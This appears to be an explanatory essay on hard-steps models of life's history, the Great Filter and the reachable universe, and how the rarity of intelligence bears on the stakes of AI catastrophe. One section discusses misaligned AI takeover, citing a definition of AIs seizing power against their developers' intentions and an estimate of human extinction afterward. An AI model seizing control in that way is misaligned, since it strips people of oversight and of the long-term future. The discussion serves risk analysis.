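# What hard-steps models of life's history imply for the stakes of AI catastrophe

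## How could the history of life bear on the stakes of AI catastrophe?

Hard-steps models are mathematical accounts of why intelligent life took so long to appear on Earth. The planet formed a little over 4.5 billion years ago, and humans appeared very recently, with perhaps a billion years left before the brightening Sun makes the surface too hot for them. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the first of these models in 1983. He supposed that evolution had to pass one or more hard steps to produce intelligence. A hard step is a required transition that life can attempt repeatedly, but whose average waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. In his model, most planets therefore become uninhabitable before intelligence appears.

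Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity or take control from it. Part of the loss would lie in the far future, in the galaxies that humanity's descendants might otherwise have settled. If other civilisations are common, they would settle many of those galaxies anyway, but if there are none within range, whether the whole region stays lifeless depends on what happens on Earth. The history of life is evidence about how rare intelligence is, so it also bears on how much would be lost in an AI catastrophe. People dispute every step of this argument, including the first, which is Carter's inference from the history of life to the rarity of intelligence.

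### Carter's argument from the clock

Carter's reasoning depends on an observer selection effect, which is that people can only make observations from places where people could come to exist. Carter (1983) introduced the idea in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* with the example of someone who is losing wheat from a barn and wants to know whether mice or rats are to blame. They set a trap and catch a mouse, which looks like evidence that mice are the culprits. But if the trap was an ordinary mousetrap, too small for a rat, it would have caught a mouse on either theory, so the catch doesn't help them tell which theory is right.

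Any observer will find that life arose on their own planet, whether it arises on every suitable planet or on one in a trillion. Carter concluded that the mere existence of life on Earth cannot show that life starts easily.

Whitmire disputes even this much, according to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). He holds that one should judge the probability of life on Earth as it stood before life appeared, when Earth could still have remained lifeless. On that approach, life's appearance is evidence that it starts easily. The same reasoning would extend to intelligence, and would then count against everything Carter goes on to infer. The disagreement is about how to reason from one's own existence, where two rival rules, the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions, give different answers.

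Carter's main argument adds a second piece of evidence, the date of humanity's arrival. He compared three lengths of time. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years. The third is the average time evolution would need to produce observers on a planet like Earth if there were no deadline, which biologists cannot calculate even roughly.

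The two known figures agree to within a factor of about two, which Carter thought odd. The pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things, while the lifetime of a star depends on the weakness of gravity. Nothing obvious connects the two, so they might have differed by many powers of ten. He asked what the unknown average would have to be for the coincidence to make sense.

Suppose first that the average is about equal to the Sun's lifetime. That would fit the dates, but only by assuming another coincidence between unrelated quantities. Carter set this case aside as implausible in advance, without claiming to refute it, and would return to it only if the alternatives failed.

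Suppose instead that the average is much shorter, say 100 million years. Observers would then usually appear on young planets, with nearly all of their star's life ahead of them. Humans did not, and Carter ruled this case out because he found it hard to think of any reason why evolution here should have taken so much longer than average.

The remaining possibility is that the average is much longer than the star's lifetime, for instance a trillion years. Evolution would then fail on most planets, but this is consistent with humans being here, because observers find themselves only on the exceptional planets where it succeeded before the star died. There is no reason why it should have succeeded much earlier than that, so observers should expect a good part of their star's life to be gone already, as humans find.

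Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gave the example of a hard step as rolling two sixes in a row within twelve throws of a die. Without a limit, this takes 42 throws on average. With the limit, about three players in four fail, and those who succeed need about seven throws on average, because only successes within the first twelve throws count. If the player must instead roll three sixes in a row, which takes 258 throws on average without a limit, far fewer players win, but the winners still need about seven throws. Someone who met only winners could see that they had used much of their allowance, but couldn't tell from that how unlikely winning had been.

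The late arrival of intelligent life on a planet is evidence that it was unlikely to evolve there, but very little evidence of how unlikely. Carter nonetheless concluded that civilisations like humanity's are likely to be "exceedingly rare" even if planets like Earth are common. He called the evidence "rather strong" but granted that a probabilistic argument of this kind could not be watertight.

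Later work on the climate has made the timing more striking. In 1983 Carter took the Earth to have about 5 billion good years left. By 2007 he was working with about 1 billion, because the Sun's growing brightness will destabilise the climate long before its hydrogen runs out. On that reckoning life has used about five sixths of its time. (How late observers should expect to be depends on the number of hard steps, through a simple power law.)

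The weakest point in Carter's argument is his dismissal of the short case. Carter, a physicist, could not think of a reason for a long delay. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Earth scientists and astronomers, suggests one: the atmosphere may have lacked enough oxygen for animals, let alone people, during most of the planet's history. If so, evolution may have moved quickly once conditions allowed it. The paper offers this as a testable alternative and does not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. But Carter's inference depends on the assumption that nothing in the environment held evolution back.

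### The empty sky and the Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (1998), an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a separate argument that something about the path to intelligence, or beyond it, is very unlikely. The argument starts from the apparent absence of other civilisations in the sky and doesn't rely on the dates of events in life's history. In it, Hanson asks what becomes of civilisations that survive.

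Hanson expected some of them to become expanding civilisations, which spread between stars and galaxies and use the resources they find there. (These are also called "grabby", "loud" or "space-faring" civilisations.) Expansion requires only a few members of a society who want to leave, even if most prefer to stay, and those few will have more descendants. Even a population absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for its computers. The travellers could be machines, and Hanson thought self-reproducing machine intelligences, in craft weighing less than a kilogram, might be possible within a few centuries.

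Such a civilisation should be easy to see. It might turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, enclose the star, or take it apart for materials. Yet astronomers have had great success explaining what they see, from the planets to distant galaxies, by lifeless physical processes, so the sky appears empty of such civilisations. Hanson reckoned that these observations cover a billion trillion stars, none of which seems to have produced an expansion that has reached Earth.

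The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter becomes an expanding civilisation. He listed nine stages on the way: a suitable star system, a molecule that can reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled organisms, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and expansion into space. At least one step on this path must be far less likely than it looks.

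Hard steps could make up much of the filter, but some of it could consist of try-once steps, which are conditions that a planet has only one chance to meet, such as forming around the right kind of star. Some of the filter could also lie ahead. Hanson therefore thought that finding independent life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get this far, the more of the filter humanity still has to face. *The Great Filter* and Carter's paper are still standard references. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) restates Carter's argument and Hanson's stages, and notes the newer proposal that there were no hard steps.

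According to Mills and colleagues, most scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence are not puzzled that they have found none, because they have examined so little of the possible range of signals. This is a reasonable explanation for not detecting quiet civilisations with radio transmitters, but a weaker one for not seeing civilisations that rebuild whole galaxies, which ordinary astronomy should detect.

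The speed of expansion is a more serious complication. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) points out that if very fast expansion is easy, present surveys would probably detect nothing even if a substantial fraction of the universe were already occupied. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), when light from the start of an expansion at half the speed of light first reaches us, the frontier has already covered half the distance. An expansion at close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we could see it. Seeing no expanding civilizations is therefore good evidence that nobody has expanded nearby or long ago, but much poorer evidence about who will eventually hold the distant galaxies, which make up most of what is at stake in an AI catastrophe.

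### How much is within reach

The amount at stake is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. A light signal leaving Earth today will eventually reach any galaxy now less than about 16.5 billion light years away, but none beyond that. The region within this limit is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a nearly identical radius of 16.6 billion light years. The observable universe, from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The reachable universe therefore has (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the observable universe's volume, and contains some 20 billion galaxies.

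These are upper limits. Craft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would reach a tenth of the distance, and so a thousandth of the matter. The figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no outer limit, and every expanding civilisation would eventually meet others.

Whether anything ever sets out from Earth, and what goals it has, matters far more than when it leaves. Each year about three galaxies move permanently out of reach, which is one in five billion of those now reachable. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them.

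Ord's distances also imply that expanding civilisations must be far rarer than one per galaxy for humanity to have its reachable universe to itself. A second civilisation that set out today from up to 33 billion light years away could compete for part of that region, because its own reachable region would overlap with humanity's. A sphere of that radius has eight times the volume of the reachable universe and, at the same density, holds roughly 160 billion galaxies. If one galaxy in a million produced an expanding civilisation at about the present time, there would be some 160,000 potential competitors. Humanity could expect to have no competitors only if such civilisations were rarer than about one in 160 billion galaxies, and they would have to be rarer still to account for those that set out earlier and could come from farther away.

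### Three outcomes under one name

Different kinds of "AI catastrophe" would have very different effects on those 20 billion galaxies, and human survival is a poor way to sort them. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the research organisation Forethought observes that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, which is roughly the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. It is more useful here to ask whether anything from Earth expands into space, and whose goals it pursues.

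In a silent extinction, humanity dies out and nothing from Earth expands into space. AI could cause this without taking control itself. It might help someone build a weapon that kills everybody, or its own bid for power might cause a lethal pandemic and then fail, leaving machines that cannot maintain themselves. On the cosmic scale, the result is the same as if an asteroid had killed everyone, with the galaxies left to any other civilization that arises, or left unsettled if none does.

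A misaligned takeover is a different event, which people might survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it as the seizure of effectively all power by AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions. Its rough estimate of the chance of literal human extinction after a takeover is about 25%, partly because keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually obtain. This is a personal judgement on a very speculative subject, but the stakes in space hardly depend on it, because even surviving humans would have lost control of the long-term future.

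The consequences in space depend on what the successor AI, now in control, does next. If it spreads to other galaxies, it would be an expanding civilisation like any other, visible from afar, and it would claim galaxies that neighbouring civilisations might have used as well as those humanity would have used.

Or it may stay home, because it dislikes change or places no value on distant matter. This third outcome is less stable than it sounds, because the AI has to stay home more or less forever. Redwood Research notes that where several AIs share power, industrial expansion goes ahead if even some of them want it, unless the others coordinate or fight to prevent it. Hanson made the same point about human factions. And an AI that stayed home for a million years and then changed its mind would still end up with nearly everything that an early starter could have taken.

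| Outcome | If no other civilisation can reach the region | If others can |
|---|---|---|
| Silent extinction | It stays lifeless | Others take most or all of it |
| Takeover that expands | The AI takes it | The AI and others divide it |
| Takeover that stays home | All but the AI's own corner stays lifeless | Others take most of it, perhaps including Earth |

The effect of rarity on the stakes therefore depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI…*, part of a series of posts on alien civilisations, considers the hypothesis that little value is lost if humanity never creates a space-faring civilisation. If that is right, preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons matters much less for the long-term future, and work on AI safety needs new priorities. An AI that expands into space is a separate problem, because it would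 be present in the region whether or not other civilisations were. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* notes that the universe may not stay empty after humanity has gone, and that an uncontrolled AI made by humans is among the things that might fill it, possibly with worse results than human settlement.

Evidence that civilisations are common reduces the expected cosmic loss from silent extinction, or from an AI takeover that does not expand into space, to the extent that other civilisations would use the galaxies well. It does not give the same reason to expect a smaller loss from an AI that expands, because that loss depends on what the AI values and on what neighbouring civilisations would have done with the galaxies it takes.

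## How many hard steps did life on Earth pass?

Carter's argument allows for a single hard step or many. Researchers estimate the number, usually written *n*, by comparing how long intelligence took to appear on Earth with how long the planet will stay habitable. They then check the result against the dates of earlier events, such as the origin of life. Their estimates range from one to more than a dozen. The formula is simple, and most of the disagreement comes from the dates and the choice of events to count.

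### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, and intelligence needs one hard step, which would take an average time *a* with no deadline. Each year, the step has the same small chance of happening until it does. When *a* is much longer than *T*, these chances add up to about *T*/*a*. A step that takes 100 billion years on average would therefore happen on about 5% of planets that stay habitable for 5.5 billion years.

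Now suppose that *n* steps have to happen in a fixed order, with average times a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ. The chance that all of them fall within the window, in any order, is about T/a₁ × T/a₂ × … × T/aₙ. But *n* events can fall in *n*! different orders (*n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*), and only one of these is the right order. The chance of finishing in time is therefore about

Tⁿ ÷ (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

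Two steps of 100 billion years each would both succeed on about one planet in 660.

The chance of passing all *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. Doubling the time a planet stays habitable makes its chance 4 times as high with two hard steps and 64 times as high with six. So *n* affects which planets are most likely to produce intelligence, and how late in the universe's history most of it should appear. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) needed an estimate of *n* to work out that timing in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*.

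### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

The average times appear in the formula only as fixed divisors, so they affect how many planets succeed but not when the steps happen on the planets that do.

On a successful planet, the hard steps are spread through time like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces. No piece is likely to be longer than another, so each has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The last piece is the time left when intelligence appears. With four hard steps in a window of 5 billion years, the steps would come at 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years on average, leaving 1 billion years.

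As with Carter's dice, a harder step stops more planets but takes no longer on those that succeed. A step that takes a trillion years on average had to happen within the same few billion years as one that takes 100 billion. That window is so short compared with either average that both steps were about as likely to happen early in it as late. Easy steps, however, take roughly their usual time whatever the deadline. Robin Hanson noticed in 1998 that hard steps all have similar durations, a result he later called non-intuitive in *New Hard Steps Results*.

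Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. With five of them, the standard deviation of each gap's length is about 85% of the mean, so very short and very long gaps are both common.

The same power law describes cancer. A cell turns cancerous only after several mutations, each of which would take much longer than a lifetime in any particular cell. Hanson and colleagues trace the model to 1953, thirty years before Carter, and give six or seven mutations as typical for human cancers. A human body has some 30 trillion cells, so about 40% of people get cancer even though each cell is very unlikely to turn cancerous.

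*Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability* (Waltham 2017) notes that researchers have successfully tested a mathematically identical model on cancer statistics. This is good evidence that the mathematics describes real multi-step processes. It is harder to check whether intelligence evolved through such a process, because we know of only one planet that has produced observers.

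### Estimates from the two ends of the window

If the last step comes on average at *n*/(*n* + 1) of the window, then *n* is roughly the time before that step divided by the time left after it. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, use a window that runs from 4.5 billion years ago to 1 billion years from now. Humans arrived after 4.5 of those 5.5 billion years, so *n* is about 4.5, and Lingam and Loeb adopt five steps.

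Carter had used the same ratio to estimate one or two hard steps in 1983, and four to eight in 2007, when he assumed that Earth had much less time left. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, assumed that about 4 billion years had passed and 1 billion remained. His best guess was four steps, with an upper limit of fewer than ten.

If the origin of life was itself a hard step, its date gives a second estimate, because the first gap should have the same average length as the last. Hanson and colleagues calculated both estimates using a window of 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years remaining give 5.4 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or 3.9 steps. Life's appearance about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable gives 5.4 ÷ 0.4 − 1, or 12.5 steps. That gap could be as long as 0.8 billion years or as short as 0.2, so the second estimate could be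 anywhere from 5.7 to 26. They took the two results together to suggest a middle estimate of at least six.

Each of the two figures depends on the length of a single gap, so they conflict less than they seem to. If there were only four hard steps, the first would still happen within 0.4 billion years about 26% of the time. If there were twelve, at least 1.1 billion years would remain after the last about 6.5% of the time. Six or seven steps fit the two gaps together best, and every number from 3 to 13 fits at least half as well.

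### Which transitions to count

Mills and colleagues compare eight lists of hard steps from the years 1983 to 2021. All eight include the origin of life and the appearance of humans. Six include complex cells, the kind with a nucleus, from which animals and plants descend. Five include photosynthesis that releases oxygen. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler drew up one of the longest lists in 1986, and among their ten steps were a forerunner of the eye and the internal skeleton. A selection of the lists shows how far they differ:

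| Proposal | Number | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1983 | 1 or 2 | Genetic code; final development of the brain |
| Carter, 2007 | 5 or 6 | Life; photosynthesising bacteria; complex cells; sex; animals; civilisation |
| Lingam and Loeb, first list | 5 | Life; complex cells; plastids (the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis); complex many-celled life; humans |
| Lingam and Loeb, second list | 5 | Life; oxygen-releasing photosynthesis; complex cells; complex many-celled life; humans |
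| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2021 | 4 | Life; complex cells; sex; language and intelligence |

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) provides the last of these lists. It takes the number of steps as given and estimates how hard each one was.

Watson considered seven candidates, according to the magazine Nautilus. He began with a list of "major transitions in evolution" by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Its first three entries are replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code. Lingam and Loeb explain that these three came so close together that they are unlikely to all be hard steps, so one can treat the origin of simple cells as a single step.

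Mills and colleagues object to any use of that list because it has come to describe how separate living things merged into larger individuals, and because it includes events unrelated to human origins, such as the evolution of naked mole-rat colonies. This is a fair objection to treating the list as a count of hard steps, though some of its entries, such as complex cells, are plausible hard steps for other reasons.

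Hanson's result about durations implies that true hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced, so the candidates can be tested against their dates. Carter did this in 2007, dating photosynthesising bacteria to 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells to between 2.5 and 1.8 billion, sex to 1.2 billion and large animals to 0.6 billion. The gaps between his steps average about 0.8 billion years, close to the 1 billion years he thought were left. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, argues that this match would be a remarkable coincidence unless there had been several hard steps.

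The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have partly chosen the candidates for their spacing. Lingam and Loeb say they looked for five important transitions about 0.9 billion years apart for their second list, so its even spacing cannot count as evidence for the model.

The dates of the steps are also uncertain. Estimates for the start of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis range from 3.8 to 1.9 billion years ago. Lingam and Loeb choose 2.7 billion, which is 0.8 billion years later than Carter's date for the bacteria responsible. Sex may have arisen together with complex cells, which would remove a step from Carter's list and leave a long gap.

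The spacing may even be too regular. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, and that the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Counting the time before life and the time still to come, those five steps divide Earth's window into six gaps, none much shorter than 0.4 billion years. If five hard steps were timed randomly, all six gaps would be at least that long only about 6% of the time. On average, the longest would last more than 2 billion years and the shortest about 150 million. One would expect such regularity if people had discarded the candidates that fell too close together.

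### Delays, single chances and steps before Earth

The estimates so far assume that life could attempt hard steps throughout the window. If life lost time to easy steps or to waiting for the environment to change, we must subtract that delay from the time used before dividing by the time left. With 4.5 billion years used and 1 billion left, a delay of 2 billion years would reduce *n* from 4.5 to 2.5.

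The main example is oxygen, which was too scarce for large animals until roughly the last billion years. Carter considered whether this was an outside constraint on evolution. If so, the window for intelligence would be only about 2 billion years long and half used, which would bring *n* back to his original one or two.

He preferred to treat the rise of oxygen as a result of evolution, and as part of one of the hard steps or an immediate consequence of it. In that case the wait for oxygen was time spent on a hard step, and the estimate of four to eight stands. The fossil dates are the same on both accounts, so whether *n* is one or six depends on what caused the wait. (Whether delays could explain the whole record, with no hard steps, is a separate dispute.)

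Try-once steps, such as having the right kind of star, do not affect the timing of the hard steps. If only one planet in a million meets such a condition, there will be a million times fewer civilisations than if every planet met it, but the hard steps will come at the same times on the planets that do. An estimate of *n* from Earth's history therefore counts only the steps that life could attempt repeatedly.

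An early deadline can combine these effects. Hanson and colleagues give the example of a young planet that dies unless life changes its environment within the first billion years. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that a hard step could similarly compete with a faster transition that leads to a dead end. Observers would then find that the hard step had happened early, because the opportunity had closed on planets where it was slow. If the origin of life was like this, its early date is no reason to think that *n* is as high as 12.5 or that life starts easily.

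The value of *n* also doesn't always equal the number of separate events. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right sort of eye, hand, leg and stomach, and suppose the variety of each organ grows steadily with time. The chance of getting all four together then rises as the fourth power of time, so this one event would add four to *n*.

Some hard steps may have happened before life reached Earth. Carter thought it plausible that life began on Mars, where conditions may have been better at first, and that meteorites then carried it here fairly quickly. The journey would have been an easy step and the origin of life a hard one. He therefore could not choose between five steps, all on Earth, and six, with the first on Mars.

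Hanson and colleagues suggest that several hard steps could have happened elsewhere before life spread to Earth, because even the simplest known organisms are enormously complex. Such steps would count towards the total that matters for other civilisations, but we could not detect them from the dates of events in Earth's history.

### The date of the first life

The gap between the start of habitability and the start of life is very uncertain, because few rocks survive from that time and people dispute the oldest traces of life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect dates ranging from 3.5 billion years ago, for widely accepted fossils, to as much as 4.28 billion, for possible microfossils. Carbon in ancient minerals may be evidence of life 4.1 billion years ago, but Lingam and Loeb regard claims of life that early as ambiguous and use 3.7 billion.

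Molecular clocks provide another kind of evidence. They estimate how long ago species shared an ancestor from the differences that have since built up in their genes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a molecular clock study for the origin of life that gives a date of 3.9 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of everything now alive must have had ancestors, so its date is only the latest possible date for life's origin. An earlier date for that ancestor would shorten the first gap but could not show that the origin of life took a long time.

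Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, calculate that life could have taken from 36 million to 800 million years to appear. If Earth stays habitable for another 1 billion years, the longer gap implies about six hard steps and the shorter one nearly 150. The shorter gap wouldn't justify believing in 150 hard steps, because it would be better evidence that the origin of life was easy or had an early deadline of its own.

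Even so, such a quick start would not be decisive. Graham and colleagues calculate that if the origin of life was the first of five hard steps, the probability of a start at least this far from the expected time is 6.5%. With two hard steps and 1.86 billion years still to come, the probability is 2.9%.

If life started easily, its origin doesn't count as a hard step, and the time available for the hard steps should be measured from when life appeared. If life appeared 3.8 billion years ago and 1 billion years remain, *n* is about 3.8. The date of the first life therefore has a large effect on estimates that use the first gap, but little effect on those that use humanity's arrival.

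### The end of the biosphere

The remaining time matters more, because every estimate of the number of hard steps based on when humans arrived divides by it. As the Sun brightens and the Earth warms, rain dissolves rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants have too little to survive. In 1992, the climate scientists Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated that this would happen in about 0.9 billion years. Carter and most later authors based their round figure of 1 billion years on that estimate.

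Plants may survive longer than earlier models predicted. Graham and colleagues argue from recent data that rock weathering depends less on temperature than those models assumed. Carbon dioxide would then fall more slowly, and could even rise again for a time. Plants would survive until the heat killed them, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. Graham and colleagues conclude that two or three hard steps may be a better estimate than four or five.

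Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, reached similar dates with a three-dimensional climate model. They calculated dates for both extremes of how strongly weathering responds to temperature. If the response is strong, plants last another 1.35 to 1.84 billion years, depending on how little carbon dioxide they can live on. If it is weak, heat kills them in 1.68 to 1.87 billion years.

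*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tested two further threats, the weathering of sea-floor rock and random swings in volcanic carbon dioxide. Strong sea-floor weathering could lower the upper limit on the future lifespan, but a lifespan of at least 1 billion more years is still likely.

All these dates are for plants, but *n* depends on how long Earth could still produce large-brained animals, and animals might well die out before plants do. The longest estimates assume that some plants can survive a global average temperature of 65 °C, or live on 1/400 of today's carbon dioxide level.

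They also need oxygen. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) calculates that oxygen will fall below 1% of its present level in about 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years, which would keep *n* at about four. However, the paper uses a simplified type of climate model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf found to exaggerate warming, and part of the oxygen loss comes from plants running out of carbon dioxide. If plants last longer than the older models implied, oxygen probably does too.

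Dividing 4.5 billion years by each estimate shows how much the count has moved:

| Estimate of the time left | Billion years | Implied *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 (plants) | 0.1 | 45 |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 (plants) | 0.9 | 5 |
| Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021 (oxygen) | 1.08 | 4.2 |
| Graham and colleagues, 2024 (plants, weak weathering response) | 1.6–1.86 | 2.8–2.4 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026 (plants, all cases) | 1.35–1.87 | 3.3–2.4 |

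Carter wrote in 2007 that two steps would be a better bet than five or six if Earth turned out to have 2 billion or more habitable years left. The newest estimates are close to 2 billion years.

### How firmly one planet can fix the number

Better dates would help only up to a point, because Earth has only one example of each gap. To measure the resulting uncertainty, Waltham assumed that intelligence appeared 4 billion years into a 5-billion-year window, then tested which values of *n* would make that date too surprising by the usual 5% standard. Three or four steps fitted best, but he could not exclude any number from 1 to 16.

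He then added the origin of life, at 0.7 billion years after the first liquid water. This narrowed the best-fitting range to between three and six steps, and the outer limit to twelve. The result depended on the assumed dates. If only 0.5 billion years were left and life started within 0.2 billion, the best estimate rose to seven. If 1.5 billion years were left and there was no firm evidence of life before 1.9 billion years ago, the acceptable range was two to four.

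The date of humans' arrival is, on its own, weak evidence about the number of hard steps. Humans would be only about 2.2 times as likely to arrive 4.5 billion years into a 5.5-billion-year window with five hard steps as with one. That difference is too small to outweigh a good biological reason to expect a single hard step.

Two to six hard steps is a reasonable estimate from the record if life could attempt them for most of Earth's history. The recent climate models favour the lower half of that range, and a long delay would favour one or two steps. Estimates above ten depend mainly on life's early start, which has other explanations. A lower count would not by itself make intelligence common because, as Graham and colleagues point out, even a single hard step can be arbitrarily unlikely.

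## How hard was each step, and how rare does that make intelligence?

How rare intelligence is depends on how many steps there were and how hard each one was. The dates in Earth's history can rule out the possibility that a step takes, on average, much less time than the gaps between steps. But making a hard step even harder barely changes the expected dates, so estimates of rarity depend heavily on what researchers assume about hardness before looking at the record.

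### The same dates from very different odds

Suppose a planet has 4 billion years for hard steps after any delays, and intelligence needs five steps that average 75 billion years each. By the power law for hard steps, the chance of passing all five in time is (4/75)⁵ ÷ 120, or about 3.6 in a billion. If each step took ten times as long on average, the chance would be 100,000 times lower. On the planets that succeeded, the steps would still come about 0.67 billion years apart on average, and the average time left after the last step would be the same.

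Suppose the reachable universe contains 10¹⁷ habitable planets, an average of 5 million for each of its 20 billion galaxies. The easier steps would produce about 360 million civilisations, or one for every 56 galaxies, while the harder ones would produce 3,600, or one for every 5.6 million galaxies.

We can also ask how hard the steps would have to be for those 10¹⁷ planets to produce just one civilisation on average. The answer depends very strongly on how many steps there are:

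| Number of equally hard steps | Average time per step (billion years) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 890,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 44 |

If there were ten hard steps, humanity would be this rare even if each took, on average, only eleven times the time available. The newest climate models favour two or three steps, in which case at least one would have to be extraordinarily unlikely for humanity to be this rare.

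A small number of neighbours would be something of a coincidence. With five equally hard steps, the expected number of civilisations is between 1 and 1,000 only if each step averages between about 970 and 3,900 billion years. With ten steps, the range is 22 to 44 billion years. If the hardness is uncertain by a factor of a million, the region is probably either crowded or empty.

### How much the dates rule out

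Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation of the average time each step takes. They started with a spread of beliefs about that time, called the prior, and revised it in light of the evidence to get the posterior.

They gave each step's average time a log-uniform prior, which makes every power of ten equally likely. An average between 1 and 10 years was as plausible as one between 1 billion and 10 billion years. The stated range was from about five minutes, a fast doubling time for bacteria, to 10¹⁰ billion years. For each combination of averages, they calculated how likely the observed dates would be and divided by the chance that all the steps would finish while Earth was habitable. The division corrects for the fact that nobody would be here to date the steps unless all of them had finished.

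The main version of the model assumes that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appeared 1.8 billion years ago, and sexual reproduction appeared 1.2 billion years ago. It places intelligence at the present and assumes Earth will stay habitable for another 1 billion years. The table shows the probability, before and after taking these dates into account, that the average times for the steps are short enough to give an Earth-like planet more than a given chance of producing intelligence.

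| Steps included | Chance above 1% | Above 1 in 10¹² | Above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 5.9% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

More than half of the prior range for each step's average time was shorter than the habitable window, and the dates in the record exclude most of that part. A step that took a billion years, for example, is very unlikely to take a hundred million years on average.

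But once the steps' average times are much longer than the habitable window, the probability of seeing Earth's dates levels off, so the posterior in that range has the same shape as the prior.

The upper limit of the prior, which no fossil evidence could settle, therefore largely determines how rare intelligence appears to be. Suppose the dates have ruled out average times below 10 billion years for all four steps, and every power of ten from there to the limit remains equally plausible. The middle estimate is then that intelligence arises on one Earth-like planet in 4 × 10²⁰ if the limit is 10¹⁰ billion years, but on one in 4 million if the limit is 1,000 billion years.

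The published figures also don't match the stated limit. If no step could take more than 10¹⁰ billion years on average, two steps would both succeed on at least one in about 7 × 10¹⁸ planets. But the two-step calculation assigns a 32% probability to odds longer than one in 10²⁴. The calculation seems to have allowed much longer averages than the text describes, which would make intelligence look rarer.

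Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how low the limit on each step's average time would have to be to change their conclusion. With three steps, they had to cap each average at 40 billion years to assign even a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than one-in-ten chance of arising. They considered such a cap unrealistic, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

This is a good defence of the claim that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence, provided that nothing in the environment held evolution back. The claim that humanity is alone in the reachable universe is much stronger. If none of the four steps took more than about 42 trillion years on average, 10¹⁷ planets would still produce at least one civilisation on average. Concluding that we are alone therefore requires some other reason to take even longer averages seriously.

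Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a reason in the mathematics of combinations. If a transition needs a particular arrangement of *N* parts, each with two possible states, the chance of getting it at random halves with each added part. They compare this with a protein of 300 units, which could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Real proteins usually fold correctly in seconds, but only because evolution has selected ones that fold reliably. Before life began, there was no such selection. The first complex cell may have been similarly hard to produce, because it needed elaborate defences against stray genes from the bacterium inside it before those genes killed it.

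These examples show that a step could take extremely long on average, but not that any step did. Selection can build complicated things through many small improvements, as it did with the eye, and some researchers think language evolved that way. There may also be many routes to intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1995 that enough routes could make intelligence likely even if each one was very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if there were a much easier route, we should expect to find it in our own past. They are assuming that humans are typical of intelligent life, and that way of reasoning is disputed.

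In another version of the model, low oxygen prevented animals from evolving until 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence had to wait for vertebrates to reach land. Faster steps then became more plausible, but there was still a more than 60% probability that the odds of intelligence evolving were below one in 10¹². This is weaker support for rarity than it seems, because the dates no longer give much reason to think the last two steps were hard. Long average step times remain plausible mainly because the prior included them.

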